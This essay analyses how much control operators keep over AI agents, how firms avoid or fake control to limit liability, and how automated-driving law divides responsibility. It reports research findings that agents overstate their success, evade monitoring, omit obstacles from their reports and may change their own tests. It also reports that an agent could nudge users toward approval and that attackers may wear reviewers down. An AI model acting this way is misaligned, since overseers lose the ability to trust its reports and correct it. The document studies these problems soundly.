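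Approval worked better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

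| How the agent got permission | Participants | Requests per person | Unassigned actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set rules in advance could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they left most decisions until the agent was working. They then approved two-thirds of the unassigned actions that reached them.

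Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. The blocking rate therefore understates how well people protected their interests. Yan's requests also described each action in plain language and numbered at most 18, so the results are not directly comparable with those of Anthropic's testers.

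Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, although one group blocked far fewer unassigned actions than the others. Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence of being in control. People's ratings of their own AI skills are similarly poor evidence of those skills. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies from one research programme and found almost no correlation (0.055) between these ratings and test scores.

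Real permission requests can be hard to judge even for someone who is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request was uninformative. For instance, a person who approves "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

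### One supervisor, many agents

Suppose one person watches 20 agents that each take 30 actions an hour. Together they take 600 actions an hour, which leaves her six seconds to check each one. With five agents she would have 24 seconds. If she needs 30 seconds to judge an action properly, she can check 120 an hour, or a fifth of what the 20 agents do.

Agents that create other agents make this harder. In the SWE-chat data, Claude Code handed at least one task to such a "subagent" in 48% of sessions. If each of the 20 agents started four subagents that worked at the same pace, the supervisor would face 3,000 actions an hour and have 1.2 seconds for each.

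An operator may not see subagents' work at all. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Speaking of subagents' actions and instructions, one interviewee said, "honestly, you can't really perceive that". There is also a legal difficulty. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical protocols can confirm that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it that authority.

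Sending a supervisor more requests can make her less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that human attention is limited and that safety peaks when a system refers only some actions to a person. The refusal rates from Anthropic's experiment give a rough illustration. Suppose one dangerous action is hidden at random among 500 requests, and the supervisor has a 17% chance of catching it if it is among the first 50 and a 5% chance if it comes later. Her overall chance of catching it is about 6%. If a filter sends her only 20 requests, with an 89% chance of including the dangerous one, her overall chance rises to about 15%, which is still poor.

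An attacker could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Control before and after the run

Developers have responded by moving much of their supervision to other stages of the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. They aimed for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*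 (2026) warns that coding agents may change their own tests, which makes relying on those tests risky.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of practitioners said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52% said they checked the result at the end. Just under half of those who answered the questions on permissions believed they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

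Reviewing all of an agent's work afterwards may also be impossible. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reviewing 15,000 lines in a 40-hour week would mean reading 375 lines an hour and doing no other work.

Reviewing plans looks like a more promising way for operators to keep control than approving individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some rejections may reflect changed preferences, but people evidently engage more with a plan than with a series of commands. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers had agents question them while drafting a plan, to expose missing details. They also kept the plan in view during the work because they did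 not trust agents to remember it. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a tool that shows developers an agent's assumptions and success criteria before they authorise the work, and keeps the accepted plan so they can compare it with the result.

In the flight example, a plan that stated the conference dates would have given the employee a chance to spot the mistake before the agent bought anything. She would have had more control over the booking than a coordinator who approves a price, even without approving any individual action.

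### What products let operators do

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, studied 22 agent systems and found six kinds of control in their interfaces:

- a visible record of the agent's plans, reasoning and actions;
- ways to interrupt the agent or take over from it;
- a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise sensitive tasks, such as those on banking websites;
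- custom rules, for example about when the agent must ask for approval;
- a memory that the user can inspect and correct;
- a sandbox, which is a closed environment that limits what the agent can affect.

Each control has weaknesses. The reasoning shown on screen may not match what led to the action, and a user in watch mode may be looking elsewhere, as drivers of partly automated cars sometimes are. An interruption helps only if the product properly handles actions already under way. Feng and colleagues found that many products showed that a sandbox existed, but few reported whether it was still working.

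Newer platforms let people do more than approve or reject an agent's action. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can then change the details or add information before the action goes ahead.

How well a rule controls an agent depends on how it is enforced. An operator can tell an agent never to delete files, but the agent may ignore or forget the instruction. Withholding the permission to delete files stops the agent unless it finds a workaround. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which analyses 30 public accounts of users losing control of coding agents, suggests that even experienced developers can struggle to tell instructions from enforced limits. People who use agents for office work or shopping may find this even harder, because they usually know less about how the software works.

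Many users give up the firmer limits on what agents can do. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability has to be set up. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its main subscription plans in August 2026. Customers can still choose another mode or add their own rules, so they keep the right to control the agent. Otherwise, Anthropic's software makes decisions that users used to make. Auto mode also sets aside any permission a user has granted that is broad enough to let the agent run any code. Some control has therefore passed from the operator to the developer, which supports Interface's proposal to shift liability towards developers as agents become more autonomous.

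### What operators know

An operator who no longer watches each step depends on what the agent reports. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63% of practitioners had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. The SWE-chat paper cites an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9%. Even at these low rates, someone who runs 100 sessions a week could expect about two of each.

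Newer models sometimes report fewer of the problems they encounter. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An AI travel agent with the same fault might be unable to open the employee's calendar, guess the dates and report only that it had booked the flight.

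More detailed records do not always help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites experiments in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them, and in which displays that helped people find errors faster could also make them wrongly confident.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. Safety that depends on limited abilities may not last as models improve, and neither Anthropic nor its customers can count it as control.

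### High automation with high control

An operator can still have a great deal of control over an agent that nobody watches. Baum and colleagues base their idea of a written agenda partly on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated machinery, in which supervisors shift their effort to planning and learning as monitoring becomes harder. Managers supervise skilled employees in much the same way. However, employees also pick up unwritten expectations from training and conversation, and agents cannot be relied on to do this.

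Suppose the 20 agents pay a company's suppliers. The company's software lets them pay only approved suppliers, caps each agent at $5,000 a day and holds every payment until the next morning. The agents may take 600 actions an hour without asking anyone, but together they cannot pay out more than $100,000 a day, and a clerk can cancel any payment during the hold. Removing the hold would greatly reduce the company's control without making the agents more autonomous.

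Reversibility also makes the supervisor's job more manageable. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 600 actions an hour would include about five irreversible ones. If the software sent only those to the supervisor, she would have 12 minutes to check each one, compared with six seconds if she checked every action. But the software would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably, and Anthropic's estimate relies on its own model's classifications. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to catch, so the rate may be higher in other fields.

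Limits on individual actions can also fail when an agent combines permitted actions. The company might allow its agents to update suppliers' bank details and to pay approved suppliers. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let an agent send money to any account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. A reviewer who sees only the payment would have no reason to stop it.

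The evidence does not support a general rule that operators lose control as agents run for longer. Operators clearly have less control over individual steps than before, but their control over results depends on choices they make beforehand. An operator that runs agents for hours without firm limits has chosen to have less control over results.

### What would settle the question

Run length and approval rates measure how people use agents. To find out whether control is shrinking, researchers would have to track each part of it over several years:

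| Part of control | Current evidence | What to measure over time |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | People engage with plans more than with single actions | How often the finished work matches the accepted plan |
| Permissions | Firm limits exist, but many users switch them off | How many planted forbidden actions get through |
| Seeing | Weaker, especially with subagents | The share of actions that a reviewer can reconstruct from the records |
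| Understanding | Weak, and reports can omit problems | The share of planted mistakes that reviewers find |
| Stopping in time | Unclear, because interruption counts omit timing | How often someone stops a harmful action before it does damage |
| Undoing | Good for much software work, less certain elsewhere | The share of harm that operators reverse, and the cost |

The comparison would be fair only if the tasks and the supervisors' experience stayed similar. Researchers could plant the same mistakes in runs of ten minutes, one hour and eight hours, and repeat the test with each new generation of agents. They would also need a better way to assess the supervisors, because Verí reviewed 24 studies and found no validated test that covers everything a person needs to supervise an agent, from setting its permissions to recovering from its mistakes.

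Suppose supervisors caught 60% of harmful actions in ten-minute runs but only 20% in eight-hour runs. Operators would be losing control if more harm reached other people as a result, but if limits on the agents and reversals of their actions kept the harm constant, operators would still be exercising control by other means.

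## How parties avoid or fake control to limit liability

If liability depends on control, a company can reduce its liability by giving up control, disguising the control it keeps, or giving someone else control in name only. Companies had reasons to do all three long before AI agents existed, and economists have measured some of the results.

### Giving up control

Fleet Factors, a finance company, lent money to a cloth-printing business in Georgia and took its plant and equipment as security. The business went bankrupt and stopped printing in 1981. According to *Lender Liability Under CERCLA Deserves More Than a Fleeting Glance* (Perkins, 1991), the government alleged that Fleet then set prices for the remaining stock, decided whom to lay off and controlled access to the plant. It also alleged that contractors later spilled chemicals and knocked asbestos loose while selling and removing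 the equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent about $375,000 on the clean-up and sued Fleet under CERCLA, the law at issue in *Bestfoods*.

CERCLA exempted lenders that took no part in managing a polluted site. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court that wanted lenders to police their borrowers read this exemption narrowly. A lender could lose it by being involved enough in a borrower's finances to show a "capacity to influence" how the borrower treated its waste, even if the lender stayed out of daily operations.

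A trial judge in an earlier case had predicted that easy liability would make banks drop troubled borrowers instead of monitoring them. Bankers said much the same when Fleet asked the Supreme Court to hear its case. The Justice Department's *Fleet Factors Corp., Petitioner v. The United States of America* (1990) argued that the bankers had offered no evidence and had misread the ruling, because a lender still had to take some actual part in management to be liable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia's *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1993), Fleet lost at trial because of what its agents had done at the plant, so the outcome did not depend on power that Fleet had but did not use.

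Some evidence that lenders had changed their behaviour soon appeared. Healy, in *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability*, reported early results from an American Bankers Association survey in which 63% of 7,041 lenders had rejected loan applications for fear of clean-up costs. More than 275 institutions had abandoned property rather than foreclose on it. The association was lobbying for protection at the time, and these results don't show whether lenders stopped supervising existing borrowers. The claim that they did rested only on argument. Buzbee (1996), in *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries*, wrote that the ruling "may have" led lenders to forgo supervision.

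Congress changed the law in 1996. Under the amended statute, published by GovInfo, a lender does not count as taking part in management by "merely having the capacity to influence, or the unexercised right to control" a site. The lender can inspect the site, demand a clean-up and give financial advice without becoming liable. It loses its exemption from liability if it takes over decisions about hazardous waste or runs the site much as a manager would. Buzbee expected banks to investigate and monitor pollution less often once they faced less liability.

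*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) tested the effect of the change by comparing factories in the region where the 1990 ruling had applied (Alabama, Florida and Georgia) with factories elsewhere, before and after 1996. Pollution from factories in that region rose by 13.7% relative to the others, and those factories became 17.5% more likely to break an environmental rule. Production did not change, and neither did chimney emissions, which CERCLA did not cover. In the latest version (2026), affected firms also cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%.

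These results are evidence against the worry that broad liability makes lenders avoid overseeing borrowers. Lenders apparently put more pressure on borrowers when they could be liable for power they had not used. In 2021, Bellon lacked good data on firms' borrowing and had to infer that pressure from the factories' behaviour. The 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* adds evidence about the loans. Lenders that faced more liability charged more for loans, which gave firms a financial reason to pollute less, and may have monitored borrowers by making shorter loans. The comparison still assumes that nothing else changed the trend in those three states. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found a similar result for parent companies: subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% after *Bestfoods* gave some parents stronger protection from liability.

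A court gave online services a reason to avoid control when it penalised one of them, Prodigy, for supervising what its users posted. In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" message board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and Stratton sued Prodigy for defamation. Under American law, a newspaper is as liable as its writers for what it prints, but a bookshop is liable only if it knows or should know that a book is defamatory. CompuServe, a rival service, had won a similar case in 1991 because it had little editorial control and so resembled a bookshop.

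Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and volunteer "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. Prodigy said it could not manually review the 60,000 messages users posted each day. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a trial judge on the Supreme Court of New York nevertheless held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control". The judge dismissed the fear that other services would stop moderating, reasoning that customers would pay for a moderated service and so cover the added risk.

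Under Section 230, which became law in February 1996, an online service is not the publisher of content that somebody else provides. The law also protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material. One stated purpose was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*, according to the official report reproduced in Goldman's *47 USC 230's Legislative History*. Kosseff (2023), in *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?*, notes that Congress never held a hearing on the provision. The case for it therefore rested on a plausible prediction about incentives, without data on whether services had begun to moderate less.

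Section 230 let services moderate posts without becoming liable for them, but did not require them to moderate. In 1997 an appeals court read the law so broadly that it also protected services that left defamatory posts up after a complaint. Kosseff points out that the courts could have kept liability for services that knew about such posts. The 1996 change for lenders had a similar weakness, because Congress also removed a penalty for supervising there without giving anyone a new reason to do it.

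Franchisors can also reduce their risk of liability by recommending safety measures instead of requiring them. In *Miller v. McDonald's*, detailed rules about preparing food helped the customer's case against the franchisor. In *Wu v. Dunkin' Donuts* (2000), by contrast, attackers assaulted a woman who was working alone at night in a New York shop. Dunkin' Donuts had recommended security equipment to its franchisees but left the decision to them, and a federal judge held that it was not liable. The judge also warned that liability for such advice could discourage franchisors from giving it.

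The evidence that franchisors cut safety guidance is weak. The International Franchise Association, a trade group, said that franchisors became more distant after 2015, when American labour regulators decided that indirect or unused control could make a company a joint employer. But the association was campaigning against that decision, and its estimates covered costs and jobs, not accidents.

Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to chase late rent. A manager must approve any letter that threatens eviction before it is sent, and the company logs every letter. Its lawyer warns that the approvals and logs would help a tenant prove that the company controlled the agent. So the company lets the agent send all letters without approval, gives it access to every tenant's file and stops keeping logs. When the agent threatens to evict a tenant who has paid, the company says that it gave no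 such instruction and never saw the letter.

The company no longer exercises control over the agent but has kept the right to control it, since it could restore the old settings in a minute. A court that required proof that the company directed this particular letter might not hold it liable. Calling the agent "rogue" would help the company look uninvolved, which is part of what FTC chair Ferguson objects to.

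This is a prediction. Operators have switched off permission checks, and some products have kept sparse logs, but convenience explains that behaviour at least as well as fear of lawsuits does. Borrowers and Prodigy users make their own decisions and can be sued for them, unlike the rental agent. If the property company escapes liability, the tenant may have nobody to sue except the agent's developer.

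### Disguising control

A company that needs control may prefer to keep it and write contracts that describe a looser relationship. Uber's British contracts described the company as a booking agent for independent drivers who contracted directly with passengers. In *Uber v. Aslam* (2021), drivers claimed the minimum wage and paid holiday, which the law gives to "workers" but not to people running their own businesses.

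The UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the drivers. Uber set the fares and wrote the contract terms. It temporarily logged drivers out of the app if they turned down too many trips, and could drop those whose ratings fell too low. It also limited contact between drivers and passengers, which made it hard for drivers to build up their own customers. The judges refused to start from the written contract because Parliament had passed the employment laws to protect people who could not negotiate their terms. Letting employers avoid those laws by careful drafting would defeat their purpose.

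California attacks the same problem by changing who has to prove what. Its "ABC test", which the state's highest court adopted in 2018 and the legislature extended in 2019, presumes that a worker is an employee. To show otherwise, the hiring company must prove all three of these:

- **A:** the worker is free from its control, both under the contract and in fact;
- **B:** the work is outside the company's usual business;
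- **C:** the worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Part B makes hiding control much less useful. A ride-hailing company could persuade a court that it never told drivers what to do and still lose, because driving passengers is its business. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and others instead changed the law by spending about $200 million on a successful ballot measure that exempted app-based drivers who meet certain conditions.

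A study for the US Labor Department in 2000 found that 10% to 30% of the employers that states audited had misclassified workers as independent contractors. Some of those employers may have misunderstood the rules rather than deliberately evaded them. *Aslam* and the ABC test concern pay and working conditions, so neither decides who compensates a pedestrian after a crash.

Courts have also looked past labels in cases about harm to outsiders. Prodigy's contract with Charles Epstein, who led the Money Talk board, stated that he was not its employee, representative or agent and was solely responsible for his actions. It also required him to post at least 120 notes a month, file monthly reports and get approval for promotions. The judge reasoned that "talismanic language does not determine an agency relationship" and held that Epstein was Prodigy's agent.

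CompuServe had hired another company to manage and edit the forum on which the disputed newsletter appeared, following standards that CompuServe itself had set. The court still found that CompuServe had little or no editorial control. It had good reason, since CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it went online. But the case shows how a company can set the rules, pay someone else to apply them and still be found to have little control, which lowers its risk of liability.

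The property company could copy this arrangement by paying a small firm to run the rental agent, under a contract that names the firm as the agent's "sole operator". If the property company still writes the agent's standing instructions, chooses which tenants it contacts and can shut it down, a court following *Aslam* would probably ignore the label. The case would be harder if the property company only set a target, such as collecting 98% of rent within five days, and the small firm chose aggressive settings to meet it. The target would then influence every letter the agent sends, even though it doesn't look like an instruction to threaten anyone.

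No court has yet decided a case quite like this about an AI agent. The dispute over Workday's hiring software comes close, because the company says its customers configure the features in question. That may be true, and a court can find out by checking who could change each setting and who did, if someone kept the records.

### Control in name only

Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the system's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design.

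Elish's 2019 paper on the idea discusses two disasters. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Many accounts blamed the operators, who thought the valve was shut. But the light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height, then returned control to them without warning in an emergency.

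Two case studies show that someone can be in charge on paper and still lack the information or practice needed to act well. The prosecution of the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 self-driving crash raised the same concern. Two case studies are too few to show how often people take the blame unfairly.

Legal rules that require a human supervisor can make someone responsible for an algorithm without giving them effective control over it. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, since they over-rely on some recommendations and wrongly override others. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can buy a poor system, point to the official who reviews its decisions, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

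Approval buttons on AI agents create the same risk. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a click on "approve" is weak evidence that the user controlled the result. Feng and colleagues add that an agent might learn to nudge users towards approval. For example, an agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks could learn to describe risky actions in reassuring terms.

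Terms of service can make users responsible for supervision. OpenAI's December 2024 terms told users to check output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. That is reasonable for someone who asks for a draft letter and has time to read it, but much less so for someone whose agent sends hundreds of messages while they sleep.

Suppose the property company hires a part-time reviewer whose contract makes her responsible for every letter she approves. She receives 400 letters in a two-hour shift, which gives her 18 seconds for each. Checking a letter against the tenant's account takes three minutes, so she would need 20 hours to check them all. If the agent threatens a tenant who has paid, the company can produce a record showing that a trained employee approved the letter.

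Researchers have observed the weak approvals that make such a scheme possible, but the idea that companies will hire reviewers mainly to absorb blame is still a prediction. In most legal systems, the scheme would not spare the company from paying tenants, because the company is liable for the negligence of its employees, including the reviewer. It would do more to protect the company's reputation and senior managers. Terms of service protect a developer from liability more effectively, because users are not its employees.

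### Four possible repairs

One solution is to keep basing responsibility on control, but to measure control by the power a company holds instead of how much it uses that power. The property company could not then reduce its liability by ending approvals, because it could still change the agent's permissions. Bellon's results support this approach, since lenders seem to have done more when power they had not used could make them liable.

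A right-to-control rule can reach parties that have no realistic way to use their right, as a case discussed by the *Stratton Oakmont* judge shows. Apple growers sued local television stations for broadcasting a critical report by the network CBS. The stations had a contractual right to drop the report and a three-hour delay in which to do it. The court refused to hold them liable because every station would have needed a permanent staff of editors to check the network's programmes. For agents, the rule could reach a payment network that can block any purchase but has no sensible way to judge it. It would also reach the reviewer with 18 seconds per letter, unless courts counted only powers that someone can realistically use.

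A company could still avoid liability by actually giving up control, for instance by choosing an agent whose permissions only the developer can change. Liability would then move to the developer. If responsibility should follow control, this is the right result, as long as the company chose the product carefully.

Courts could also presume control when records are missing. Suppose a wrongly evicted tenant sues the property company for $50,000. With full logs, the company has an 80% chance of losing, so it expects to pay $40,000. Without logs, the tenant has trouble proving anything, so the chance falls to 30% and the expected payment to $15,000. Deleting the logs therefore saves the company $25,000. If a presumption raises its chance of losing without logs to 90%, it expects to pay $45,000 and is better off keeping the logs.

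The judge in *Stratton Oakmont* reasoned similarly. Prodigy said it had stopped reviewing every message by hand long before the posts about Stratton, but the judge noted that it had produced no documents to show this. But existing American rules do not go far enough for agents. A federal court can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party destroyed them to keep them from the other side. The rule also covers only records that the party should have kept because it expected a lawsuit. A company that never switched logging on has destroyed nothing, so lawmakers would first have to require logs.

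The presumption of control should apply to whichever company decided not to keep the records. Otherwise a small operator could be liable because its supplier's product had no logging feature. Even then, some companies will pay damages without proof that they controlled anything. Accepting that result means partly accepting the view that liability should not depend on control.

If companies had a duty to supervise their AI agents, a lack of control would be the company's fault. The property company could not defend itself by saying that nobody had read the letters, because it would have been required to have someone read them. Such a duty adopts the main idea behind meaningful human control, that people must be able to use the control they have. It also risks the problem that Green describes, since the cheapest way to meet the duty is to hire a nominal supervisor.

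Green proposes requiring government agencies to show in advance that using an algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would have a chance to review the proposal. Feng and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators check whether an agent's controls work as expected, starting with those that companies have the least commercial reason to provide, such as warnings that an agent may be escaping its sandbox.

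The property company, or preferably an outsider, could easily test the reviewer by slipping 20 wrong letters into her queue each month. If she caught only two, the company and a court would know that her approval was nearly worthless. The company would then have to give her fewer letters, more time or a better way to spot mistakes, and could not reasonably blame her for the 18 she missed.

The remaining fix is to drop the control test and make the operator pay for any wrongful harm the agent causes. Approvals, logs and job titles would no longer affect whether the tenant is compensated. On compensation, this fully concedes that liability should not depend on control. Mukherjee and Chang, who favour this approach, expect moral crumple zones wherever courts try to separate intertwined human and machine contributions.

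Companies would still try to avoid paying. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to escape liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large company can leave dangerous work to a small one that has few assets and will go bankrupt if it loses a lawsuit. The property company could do the same with the small firm that runs its rental agent, so a strict rule would also need compulsory insurance.

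A strict rule also has to define who the operator is, and the property company would point to the contract that names the small firm. A court could still end up examining who really controlled the agent. Legislators could avoid much of that argument by borrowing part B of California's test and presuming that an agent's operator is the business whose ordinary work it does. The property company would then be the presumed operator because collecting rent is part of its ordinary business, regardless of who holds the password.

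## How responsibility has been divided in automated driving

Carmakers have been automating parts of driving for decades, so lawmakers and courts have had more practice dividing responsibility for cars than for AI agents. Engineers describe how much of the driving is automated using a scale from SAE International, a standards body.

| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road | Who must step in |
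|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help at most | Person | Person |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Person | Person |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Person | Person, at any moment |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions | System | System, by bringing the car to a safe stop |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | System | System |

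A Level 2 car can steer and brake for miles, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and has to watch the road throughout. In a Level 3 car, she may look away until the system signals her to take over. Whether it is fair to blame her for what happens next depends on how quickly a distracted person can start driving again.

### How long drivers need

In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published a simulator experiment in which 26 people let a car drive itself at 70 mph and took over when prompted, in non-emergency conditions. The median time to take over was 4.6 seconds when people had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest handover took almost 26 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels about 800 metres.

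A driver can have her hands on the wheel well before she has proper control of the car. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those with five seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after a period of automated driving.

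Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies in 2019. People took over more slowly if they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and faster if they had already practised a handover in the same experiment. Drivers on real roads rarely get that practice, so they may be slower than the people in these studies.

### Britain's "user-in-charge"

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must authorise a car before it counts as self-driving. Part 1 of the Act requires that the car be able to travel autonomously, "safely and legally", in the places and circumstances its makers intend it for. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the safety standard is that of careful and competent human drivers.

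Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau notes that a licensed operator must also oversee any journey made with nobody ready to take the wheel.

The "user-in-charge" is a person who is in the car and could control it but is not doing so. While the system is driving, she is not criminally liable for how the car drives, so prosecutors cannot charge her if it runs a red light. She is still responsible for things within her power, such as paying tolls and not leaving the car parked illegally. She also commits an offence if she switches the system on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if someone dies as a result.

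When the car needs her to drive, it issues a "transition demand", and her immunity lasts until a transition period ends. After that she is liable as an ordinary driver, unless the car breached certain conditions of its authorisation. The immunity can also cover the first moments after she takes the wheel. If the car drifts across the centre line, she grabs the wheel and the car hits a van a second later, she is not guilty as long as she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have in that second. This rule fits the experiments because it does not treat her as having full control the moment she touches the wheel.

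To rely on the immunity, a person must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. This may be difficult in practice because the best evidence will be the car's data, which the company may hold.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Interface modelled its scale of agent autonomy on both British laws.

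Much of the 2024 Act has yet to take effect, so courts have not tested the immunity. The official online text still marks some provisions as "prospective", and *Automated Vehicles Act*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes the Act as light on detail, with many regulations still to come. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Germany's keeper

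German law gives the injured person a more direct claim. Since 1909, the "keeper" of a motor vehicle has been strictly liable for deaths, injuries and property damage that its operation causes. The keeper is usually the owner, but can be someone who leases the car. The keeper is liable whether the keeper, a friend or a computer was driving. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a landslide.

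The person in the driver's seat is also liable, but only if she was at fault, which the law presumes unless she proves otherwise. Since 2017, drivers have been allowed to turn their attention away while a Level 3 system drives, as long as they stay ready to take over when the system alerts them or when obvious circumstances require it. At the same time, legislators raised the cap on the keeper's strict liability for automated driving. It is now €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries, twice the cap for ordinary driving.

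If a leased car that is driving itself causes a cyclist €80,000 of injuries, she can claim from the keeper's compulsory insurance without finding out which system was on or who was watching. Any argument about control comes after she has been paid, when the insurer can pursue the manufacturer if defective software caused the crash.

Liability under the rule still depends on general control over the car, but not on control over the particular manoeuvre. German courts define the keeper as the person who uses the vehicle at their own expense and has the power to decide how it is used. If a thief takes the car, the thief is liable in the keeper's place, unless the keeper's carelessness made the theft possible.

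### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was behind the wheel. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), a police report stated that she had been streaming a television show on her phone in the minutes before the crash.

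The car's sensors first registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*. At 40 mph, a car travels about 100 metres in that time. But the software could not consistently classify her as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had also disabled automatic emergency braking during automated driving to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", and left the operator to intervene.

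The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not decide who is legally liable, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the failures of the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", which was Uber's weak safety culture. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

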